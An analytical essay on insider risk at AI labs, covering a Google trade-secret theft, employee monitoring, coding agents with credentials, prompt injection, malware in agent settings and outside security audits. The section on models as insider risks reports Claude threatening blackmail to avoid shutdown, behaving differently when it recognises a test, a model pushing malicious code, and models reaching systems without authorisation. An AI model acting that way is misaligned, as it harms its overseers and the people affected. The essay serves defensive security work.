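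According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets Ding took concerned Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They were know-how rather than model weights, and 14,000 pages of text take up so little space that a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him.

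He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this evaded Google's data-loss prevention, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. It may have worked because the new PDFs would not have had the original files' names, labels or hashes. The destination may also have helped, since a filter would have had to distinguish an employee's personal Google Cloud account from the many that Google's staff use for work. He uploaded about 25 documents a week on average, which might not stand out in a busy engineer's activity.

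Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents properly, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent. Prosecutors had said that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work related to them. Both claims may be true, since most of what Ding copied was not among the 105 trade-secret documents. The jury rejected the lawyers' argument as a defence to theft, but it is still a fair criticism of how Google detected misuse. Opening a document is not suspicious when 160,000 people are allowed to open it, and a filter that relies on labels fails if the labels are wrong.

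Google first detected a smaller theft by Ding, who uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 587 days before.

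Google's logs had therefore recorded the theft, but its monitoring and alerting had failed. The most harm may have occurred in the three weeks after the first alert. According to trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which was after he had signed the statement. If Google had searched his full history on 8 December, it would probably have found the uploads before he made that copy. Labs should routinely search an employee's full history after any confirmed transfer to a personal account, whatever the employee's explanation.

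The case also shows the value of combining signals from unrelated sources. The December upload had a plausible innocent explanation, and a conference talk might have had one too, but together they were damning. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

On three days in December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was working in the United States. If his account had logged in from a Chinese address on those days, the scans should have triggered the Impossible Location Signal, but prosecutors mention no such alert in their account of how Google caught him. He may not have logged in on those days, or he may have hidden his location. Google's investigators eventually learned from surveillance video that someone else had scanned the badge.

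In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage requires a link to a foreign state. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts. He found that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

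On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding for the thefts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

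Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding in court, but it is bad news for defenders, because Google has one of the largest security teams in the world and still took 19 months to notice him. It might never have noticed a more careful thief who stayed away from investor conferences.

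### Deterrence, investigation and the cost to staff

Some people steal less if they know that somebody is watching. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters, and reported in *Cleaning House* (2015) that theft fell by about a fifth. But monitoring may do less to deter someone with a stronger motive than a waiter who pockets the price of a drink. Ding had a company to build, and he copied files even though he evidently knew that Google watched for copying, since he disguised it.

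Monitoring can also backfire. In *Stripped of Agency*, Chase Thiel and colleagues found that workers under surveillance felt less responsible for their own conduct and broke more rules, though the effect was weaker when they thought their employer treated them fairly. Neither study involved an AI lab, so any estimate of how well monitoring would deter a lab's researchers is mostly guesswork.

The case for using logs to investigate misuse is much stronger. Google was able to work out what Ding had taken within days of starting to look, and the FBI had a search warrant about a week later. Good logs also protect honest staff. Without them, the engineer with the infected charting package would have had little to support her claim that she was asleep when someone copied the training code.

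The burden of monitoring falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. In the example above, about 50 honest employees come under suspicion every month, and some will find out. To detect misuse more accurately, a lab may want to add data about employees' finances, health or performance reviews. Such data might be a useful second signal, but collecting it is intrusive, and employees who fear it have a reason to hide problems the lab would want to help with. Monitoring can also expose someone who is gathering evidence for a legitimate complaint, because copying a few documents for a regulator looks much like stealing them.

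A lab can reduce these drawbacks by monitoring its most valuable files more closely than its people. It learns a good deal from a complete record of who opened the weights, the signing keys and the main design documents, and fairly little from keystrokes or private messages. It can also hide names in alerts until two people agree that a case deserves a closer look, and log every search the security team makes. Staff should know what the lab records, but not the exact thresholds, because a thief who knew them could work slowly enough to avoid an alert. Prior notice is also a legal matter in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in 2017 because its courts had upheld an employee's dismissal without establishing whether his employer had warned him that it would read his messages.

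How long to keep logs is the hardest of these choices. Deleting them early protects privacy, but the last of Ding's main uploads was 241 days old when Google looked for it. If Google had kept its logs for only 180 days, as GitHub does with most entries in its audit log, it would have found none of those uploads. A sensible compromise is to keep records about the most valuable files for several years and delete other records, such as those of general web browsing, after a few weeks.

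## AI coding agents that hold developer credentials

An access log often can't show whether an engineer did something herself or a coding agent did it with her credentials. If she asks an agent to fix a failing test and goes to lunch, the log records all of the agent's actions under her name. This matters more as labs give agents more of their engineering work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly rely on their own models for machine-learning engineering and research, and that outsiders know little about how.

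### Tool, dependency or insider

If a coding agent is a tool, like a text editor, the engineer who uses it is responsible for the result, so the lab's controls apply to her. The lab limits her permissions and has a colleague review her code. This works when the agent waits for her to accept each line it suggests, but works badly when it runs commands for an hour without her, because she has to answer for decisions she never made.

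An agent is also a dependency, since a lab installs and updates it like any other package. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source code by mistakenly publishing a file to npm. According to VentureBeat, no human reviewed the build before it was published. The mistake exposed only Anthropic's own code, but an attacker who got into the build could have exploited the same lack of review to reach users' laptops. Pinning and a minimum release age protect against a bad version of the program on the laptop, but they don't cover the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers, where a customer can't check its hash.

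Finally, an agent has authorised access that could harm the lab. If that makes it an insider, it needs limits and monitoring separate from those on the engineer who started it.

| If the agent is | The main worry is | The lab relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | An engineer who accepts bad output | Her permissions, her training and code review |
| A dependency | A corrupted version or settings file | Pinned versions, delayed updates, review of settings |
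| An insider | Misuse of access that the lab granted | A separate account, narrow permissions, logs, human approval |

A lab needs the controls in every row, because pinning doesn't stop a genuine agent from following a stranger's instructions, and a narrow token doesn't stop a corrupted agent from damaging the one repository it can reach. Treating an agent only as a tool is the riskiest choice, because tools normally run with all their user's permissions.

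### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works on a copy of a repository in a container. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that the container logs in to GitHub with a short-lived token. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that Codex's software could treat part of a branch's name as a command. Someone who could name a branch in a shared repository could therefore obtain the token of a colleague who ran Codex on it. OpenAI rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by February 2026. BeyondTrust disclosed it on 30 March.

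SecurityWeek attributed the flaw to how Codex's software handled the name, so a model with better judgement would not have helped. OpenAI could fix it with ordinary engineering. TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* lists stricter input checks and tighter token controls.

Prompt injection is harder to repair. In this attack, an outsider puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a bug report or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the engineer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which a researcher used prompt injection to extract source code and Amazon cloud keys from private repositories through GitHub's Copilot Chat. Software can reliably separate a branch name from a command because each has a fixed place, but a model receives the engineer's request and the bug report as one stream of text and has to determine which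 parts to follow.

AI developers train their models to better recognize injected instructions, with partial success. A chart from the International AI Safety Report 2026, reproduced by the security company Aikido, shows that most models released between May 2024 and August 2025 remained vulnerable, although attacks succeeded less often over time. Newer models may well do better, but an attacker can keep trying. If an injection has a 1 in 200 chance of working each time an agent reads it, and agents read it 500 times, the chance it works at least once is about 92 percent, assuming the attempts are independent.

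A lab should expect some prompt injections to succeed and limit the damage they can do. Secrets are most exposed when an agent can read them, reads text from strangers and can send data out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents an injection from stealing the secrets. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public can work without secrets, while one that edits private training code can usually work without access to the open internet. Neither restriction stops an injected instruction from making the agent damage the code, so someone still has to review its changes.

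### Malware in an agent's settings

Some coding agents' settings files can list commands to run at the start of every session. Developers use these commands to set up their environment, load credentials or check the versions of their tools, according to the security company Tenable. In May 2026, malware in TanStack packages used such commands to stay on its victims' machines. The malware was a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud, which had hit SAP-related packages in April.

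Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes how the worm added its own start-up command to Claude Code's settings and a similar entry for the code editor VS Code. Security Boulevard (2026) warns that removing the infected package doesn't remove these entries. An engineer could delete the package, believe her laptop was clean, and restart the malware the next time she opened her agent. The model's training gives no protection here, because the program around the model runs the command without passing it through the model.

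OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, links the editor version of the trick to an earlier campaign across more than 1,900 public repositories. The worm used it on a larger scale, writing the file into as many as fifty branches of each repository the victim's account could reach, and added the version for Claude Code. A colleague who never installed the infected package could then trigger the malware by opening one of those branches.

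According to VentureBeat, the worm also collected credentials that agents had stored, including keys for the outside services the agents connect to. An agent that works with a database, a chat service and a cloud account may keep the keys to all three in one file, so an attacker doesn't have to search for each key separately.

Tenable describes agent settings as among the most trusted and least audited files in a software company. Blake Crosley argues in an essay on agent configuration that teams should review these files as executable software. That seems right, and it adds little work because engineers seldom need to change them. A lab can require a second person to approve any change to these files in a repository, as it should for workflow files. On laptops, it can accept start-up commands only from central settings that neither the engineer nor a package can edit. After an infection,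 it has to check the laptop and also search every branch for planted files.

### Assistants that reveal restricted material

An internal assistant with access to the whole codebase can show staff material from compartments they don't belong to, even if nobody attacks it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly concerned about this, although their examples are researchers' demonstrations rather than leaks inside a lab.

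Suppose a lab restricts a new memory-saving method to one compartment, and an engineer outside it asks the lab's coding assistant why her training job keeps running out of memory. The assistant finds the method and recommends it. She hasn't opened a restricted file, and she may not realise that the answer was secret. The access log shows only that the assistant read a document it had permission to read.

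Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. The remedy is to let the assistant read only what both it and the person asking are allowed to read. If it answers in a group chat, it should read only what everyone in the chat is allowed to read.

This is feasible when the assistant answers each question from documents it retrieves from a store. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who receives a summary of a document above her clearance. It recommends labelling every document, and every passage in the search index, with its access rules, so that the search can skip what she is not allowed to see. Agencies often keep a separate store for each group of documents instead, but this duplicates data and loses context.

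Labels don't help if the lab has trained the assistant on the documents, because the weights don't record which knowledge came from which file. Fortune (2026) points out that a user with the right prompts might then extract any confidential file the model saw in training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs at their second level of protection to review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and to keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary. At the fourth level, they would also bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using assistants that send code to an outside vendor.

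It is safer to leave the few insights that a lab compartmentalizes out of an AI assistant's training data and let the assistant find them through a search that checks permissions. Training the assistant on the lab's whole codebase should make it better at the lab's work, but would also give everyone who uses it partial access to every compartment.

### Apollo's argument that models are insider risks

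Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that US agencies and contractors should class models in high-stakes posts as insider risks, alongside staff. The memo concerns national security, but most of its reasoning applies to AI labs too.

Pistillo and colleagues start from a definition much like CISA's, in which an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. This definition already covers careless employees, so a model could qualify even if it has no intentions. Excluding models would require limiting insiders to humans, which seems arbitrary when the purpose is to protect files.

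The memo's best-supported premise is that models now have such access. The US Department of War has placed models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. The premise also holds at labs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists training infrastructure, security controls and model weights among the systems that internal models can often reach.

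Most of the evidence that models can take damaging actions comes from experiments. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in such tests does not necessarily carry over to real use. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project during a July 2026 test with open internet access and some safeguards switched off, but the project's maintainer refused it.

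The premise doesn't depend on the model scheming, however, because the definition includes mistakes. An agent that pastes a password into a public bug report harms the lab even if it does so by accident.

The memo's last premise is that existing insider programmes don't cover models. Most of the US rules it examines refer to "a person" or "personnel". The premise is less true of AI companies. Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to protect against insider threats, including theft and sabotage by models. Anthropic's policy also counts AI systems as insiders.

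These premises support the recommendations by Pistillo and colleagues to test each model under hostile conditions that match its job, monitor it continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even if the testing and monitoring fail. They don't support the memo's stronger claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They also don't show that models may be the greater danger because no programme covers them yet. That would require an estimate of how often models misbehave compared with staff, and nobody has a good one.

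### Where an agent differs from an employee

AI coding agents most resemble human insiders in what they can access. An agent with an engineer's token can do whatever the token allows, and an assistant that searches every repository can read more than nearly any employee. Access limits therefore work for agents much as they do for people, but controls that depend on a person's reasons for behaving well are harder to apply to agents.

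A lab can deter some employees from theft by telling them that it keeps logs, or by dismissing a thief, but a coding agent has no career, salary or freedom to lose. It also has no debts or relatives, so bribery and extortion of the usual kind don't work. An outsider can instead try hiding instructions in text the agent will read, which costs almost nothing. An employee who refuses a bribe may report it to the security team, but an agent that ignores an injected instruction may continue its task without reporting the attempt. Labs should have agents record every suspected injection, since a failed attempt may be the only warning they get.

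Employees also differ from one another, while a lab may run thousands of copies of one model. Text that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others. If two human reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad changes, and their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of bad changes will get past both. Two copies of one model may both miss nearly the same 10 percent, so they should count as a single reviewer. One advantage of using identical copies is that a lab that corrects a fault in the model can replace them all at once.

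A lab can learn more about an agent before deployment than about a job applicant, and this is the agent's clearest advantage over an employee. Delaney and colleagues assess means, motive and opportunity for both, but they look for different evidence of motive. For staff, a lab has background checks and records of past violations. For a model, it can set up a thousand simulated jobs with fake secrets to steal. If the model steals none, the lab can be 95 percent confident that it would steal secrets in less than about 0.3 percent of similar jobs. At that rate, agents that carry out 10,000 tasks a day could still steal secrets about 30 times a day.

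The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test, and models sometimes recognise a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55 percent of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was in a test. Good test results therefore support using an agent for a job, but they are a poor reason to grant it permissions the job doesn't need.

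### Ordinary access control for agents

Each agent should have its own account, and the log should record both the agent and the engineer who started it. The lab can then tell which of them acted and can close the agent's account without locking the engineer out. The name on a commit doesn't prove who made it, because anyone can type any name, as the TanStack attacker did.

An agent's token should cover one task in one repository and then expire. The token on LiteLLM's agent platform was far broader. Short-lived tokens still need narrow permissions. Codex's tokens expired quickly, but a thief could have used one first, and an hour is enough for an automated attack like GhostAction.

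Keeping the token out of the agent's container is safer still. A separate program outside the container can check each request against a list of permitted actions and add the token before passing the request to GitHub. An attacker who ran a command inside the container would find no token to steal. The attacker could still use the permitted actions while the task was running, so the list has to be short.

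A lab can test whether these limits work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests checking whether agents can obtain computing power that nobody granted them. Delaney and colleagues propose that labs report whether agents can raise their own permissions and how much of the code they write reaches production without human review.

An agent should not be able to approve or publish a release. The approver should be someone other than the engineer who started the agent, because otherwise one person could both direct the agent that wrote the code and approve the release, which would defeat the two-person rule. Requiring a physical security key for approval also helps, because without one an agent on the approver's laptop might be able to approve the release through an open browser session.

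Agents make human review harder to sustain because they write code faster than people can read it. If an engineer's agents propose 50 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, a colleague would need more than eight hours to read them all. A more realistic policy is to require human review only for changes to training code, dependencies, release workflows and agent settings, and for every release. Automated tests and a different model from the one that wrote the code can check the rest. Some bad code will still get into the development environment, but reviewers will have time to read the changes that could do the most damage.

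## What an outside assessment can establish

Outsiders can see very little of how a lab's security controls work or how often people get around them. A third-party assessment can supply some of the missing evidence, but how much depends on what the assessors examined, how long they spent, and who chose them.

### Five kinds of assessment

A certification is a decision that a company meets a standard. For ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security, auditors check that the company has a working system for finding and managing security risks. The company decides which offices, products and systems the certificate covers.

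A SOC 2 report is an attestation, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on controls that the company itself has described, using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. Companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but the report is an opinion, not a certification, and it can list control failures that a badge on the company's website doesn't show.

In a penetration test, hired specialists look for flaws in systems that the company has named. In a red-team exercise, they pursue a goal, such as copying a file of dummy weights, by any route the rules allow, including a phone call to the help desk. Most staff don't know about the exercise, so it also tests whether anyone notices the attack. AI companies more often use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave, which doesn't test the security of the network the model runs on.

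In a continuing audit, the assessors stay at the company, or return often enough to follow its work as it happens.

| Assessment | What assessors examine | Period | Who usually pays | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certification | How the company manages security risks, within the scope it chose | Three years, with a shorter audit each year | The company | That systems outside the scope are secure |
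| SOC 2 report | Controls the company describes | One date (Type 1) or several months to a year (Type 2) | The company | That these controls would stop a skilled attacker |
| Penetration test | Named systems | Days or weeks | The company | That no flaws remain, or that none appeared later |
| Red-team exercise | Whether attackers can reach a goal, and whether staff notice | Weeks or months | The company or a government | That every other route is closed |
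| Continuing audit | Decisions, records and systems in use | No fixed end | The company, a shared fund or a government | Anything the assessors can't see |

Different assessments would have suited different incidents in 2026. A penetration tester examining TanStack's pipeline would probably have spotted the workflow that built strangers' code, but an ISO 27001 auditor might never have opened the file. A SOC 2 auditor would have been better suited to finding LiteLLM's forgotten master key, because they could have picked an entry from the list of exposed keys and asked for proof that somebody had revoked it.

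### A good rule that nobody follows

A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers only the design of controls, meaning whether they would work if people followed them. A Type 2 report also covers their operation, meaning whether people do follow them day after day.

Suppose a lab has 40 sensitive systems, and the manager of each has to check every quarter who can use it and remove anyone who no longer needs access. That is a sensible rule, and it should produce 160 reviews a year. An auditor picks 25 of them at random and asks for the signed records. Now suppose that managers completed 156 reviews but skipped all four for the server that holds the model weights. The chance that none of those four is in the sample is

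(135 × 134 × 133 × 132) / (160 × 159 × 158 × 157) ≈ 0.50.

An auditor who samples reviews at random has only an even chance of noticing a problem in those of the weights server, because they are no more likely to be selected than reviews of any other system. A lab should ask its auditor to check every review of the weights server and sample the rest.

A manager who spends 40 seconds ticking "keep" next to 60 names on an access list leaves the same signed record as one who checks each name. To tell them apart, the auditor has to repeat some of the work, for example by choosing ten names and finding out whether those people still need access to the weights. Even careful quarterly reviews could have missed CrowdSec's problem, since only two weeks passed between the apparent theft of its former employee's token and the removal of his account.

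### Doubtful certificates, and breaches despite good ones

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of selling worthless assurance. DeepDelver alleges in *Delve* that the company faked evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them, which the auditors then approved without proper checks. One allegation, according to Chio (2026) in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve has disputed some of the claims, according to Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog.

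LiteLLM was one of Delve's customers. TierZero, a software vendor, points out in a blog post that LiteLLM's website displayed SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 badges when attackers published the malicious releases of 24 March. The attackers got the publishing credentials through the compromised Trivy scanner, and an honest auditor could easily have approved LiteLLM's access rules without asking which version of the scanner its pipeline fetched. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that certification leaves a lot unchecked than that Delve's alleged fraud caused the breach.

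Some older breaches of certified companies can be explained without fraud. The American retailer Target said it had been certified in September 2013 under the payment-card industry's security standard. Two months later, thieves who had got in with a refrigeration contractor's credentials began stealing card numbers from its tills, and they took about 40 million.

The AICPA has responded to the concerns about SOC 2 by toughening peer review, in which accountants check one another's work. According to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in the Journal of Accountancy, one file is often too little to reveal a problem. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may now compare about five SOC 2 jobs from different partners at a firm and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. This should expose firms that copy their reports, but it's less likely to catch a carefully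 written report on controls that don't matter much.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may themselves be liable. It advises customers to treat a supplier's controls as unproven if the auditor's conclusions were written before the tests. This applies to AI labs that send data to firms like Mercor.

### What labs publish about outside checks

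OpenAI and Anthropic both list ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 Type 2 reports for their commercial products. Customers can usually read the full SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement. A bank can use the certificates to learn how a lab handles the bank's data, but it can't assume they cover the lab's training clusters or research code.

In its 2024 account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI reported that an outside security consultancy had carried out a penetration test of the research environment, and that it was still looking for a suitable compliance standard. OpenAI didn't name the consultancy or give the test's scope or findings, so readers can't tell whether the testers reached the model weights.

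Labs disclose much more about outside checks of their models than about outside checks of their security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards. A model could do well on all of these tests even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server.

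METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a lab can withhold from a published assessment, although it isn't a security audit. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

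A security assessor would have to withhold even more, because a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers. But the assessor could publish the scope, dates, number of serious findings and how many the lab had fixed. No frontier lab appears to have published an outside assessment of its whole development environment in even that much detail.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers theft and tampering by dishonest researchers as well as hackers, but it does not cover algorithmic insights.

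The framework must also explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. SB 53 doesn't require an outside security audit. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that provision before passing the bill. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework, but only if someone discovers it.

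New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, as amended closely follows California's law and also relies on a published framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes mandatory independent evaluation as a step beyond what either state requires.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. Its voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. A company that signs the Code has to state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. The suggested measures include independent security reviews and red-team exercises, but the company can substitute others that achieve the same aim.

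| Rule | Security duty | Outside check of security |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | Not required |
| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Set a security goal and take measures to meet it | Among the listed measures, but signatories can substitute others |

The Code therefore comes closest to requiring an outside check, but it applies only to companies that choose to sign. Its terms on model evaluations are firmer, and signatories promise to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, point out that it is still unclear what counts as sufficient.

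### Assessors as a route into the lab

An assessor with enough access to find a serious weakness often has enough to exploit it, or to accidentally expose it to someone who will. The RUSI study *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of giving outsiders this access: model theft, reconstruction of a lab's methods, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the job ends. It rates each one against the kind of access an assessor has.

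| Evaluator's access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Bypassed safeguards |
| Reading weights and architecture | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Tampering, bypassed safeguards, harmful use of the model, access that continues too long |
| Training data | Reconstruction of methods, accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that continues too long |

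The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google, which has its own interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the study. Many of the study's examples are incidents unrelated to an evaluation. One of the closest real cases is the leak of a Meta model after the company had sent it to approved outside researchers.

The study focuses on people who evaluate models. A security assessor would need much of the access in the last row, plus network diagrams, lists of privileged accounts and the results of earlier tests. Together, these are close to a plan of attack. An assessor who works for several labs may keep this material for all of them, so one infected laptop could expose more than one company.

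Evaluators can also cause harm without losing anything. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models ran without their usual safeguards and reached the internet because a third party's environment was misconfigured. Anthropic called this partly a failure of operational security and has since developed practices for outside evaluators.

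Many of the remedies Hurel and colleagues propose, such as expiring credentials and session logs, are ones a lab also needs for its own staff. They also suggest keeping sensitive files in an environment that doesn't allow copying, and checking an evaluator's own security before granting access. No shared international standard covered any of this when they wrote, so each lab and evaluator had to negotiate terms.

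But limiting access too tightly can spoil the assessment. If a lab shows an assessor only the systems it considers relevant, the assessor is unlikely to find a server the lab has forgotten. A sensible compromise is to let assessors look widely but copy very little, and to have them test the route to the weights with a dummy file.

### Evaluators who work inside the lab

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants assessors to have much deeper access than they have had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) makes them one of five principles for a US law, alongside a separate principle on testing and auditing. By then, six METR employees had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic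 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The main argument for embedding evaluators resembles the argument for a Type 2 report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model. Someone who is there every day can see whether the monitoring covers every system and what happens after an alarm. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point is sound and applies equally to access reviews and approvals.

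Embedded evaluators are also insiders, so the lab has to log what they do. But a complete log of what they read would reveal the subject of their investigation to the lab's managers, a conflict that doesn't arise with ordinary staff. The lab could send those logs to a security team that reports to the board, and let managers see them only if there is evidence of misuse.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough to be useful. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority beyond what Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges the social ties and says it shares a building with some lab employees. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can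 end it at any time. The objection about authority is therefore hard to answer without a law. METR's findings still have some value, since METR disclosed in its November report that important evidence was missing.

Funding is another difficulty, because Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said, when announcing the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had proposed a law in June under which every frontier developer would hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. Read literally, that proposal would seem to rule out Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture.

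### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

Without an outside check, a lab decides what the public learns about it. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding this about Anthropic's long risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A lab also doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. If someone steals a model that can help make weapons, most of the victims will be people who never did business with the company. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to spend enough on protection against tampering. They want teams from US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' infrastructure, which makes sense because a private firm can't easily imitate a foreign intelligence service.

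Opponents of a legal requirement for outside assessment can point to SOC 2 as a warning. No general law requires a SOC 2 report, but so many customers ask for one that a software start-up can hardly do without it. Companies therefore have a reason to look for the fastest and cheapest report. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become a checkbox exercise. A legal requirement could have the same effect on AI labs, and their engineers would spend weeks collecting screenshots for auditors when they could be separating the release keys from the build.

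What an outside assessment can establish depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required pollution audits and each plant normally hired its own auditor. In the experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to some plants and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant, and that the plants then polluted less.

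Anthropic's June proposal moves in this direction, since it would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But security is harder to audit than pollution, because no instrument measures how secure a lab is. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same chimney again. The nearest equivalent for a lab is to have a second team try to break in just after it has passed its assessment.

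A compulsory assessment can also have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a US proposal in which a government body would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Such a rule would be weak if the evaluator lacked the budget to finish on time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

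Apollo's remedy is for developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or refute. Apollo proposes this for deceptive models, but it would also work well for security. A red team can test the claim "No single employee can copy the weights of our best model" in a few weeks, whereas "We follow industry best practice" is almost impossible to refute. A lab that fails the specific test also learns what to repair.

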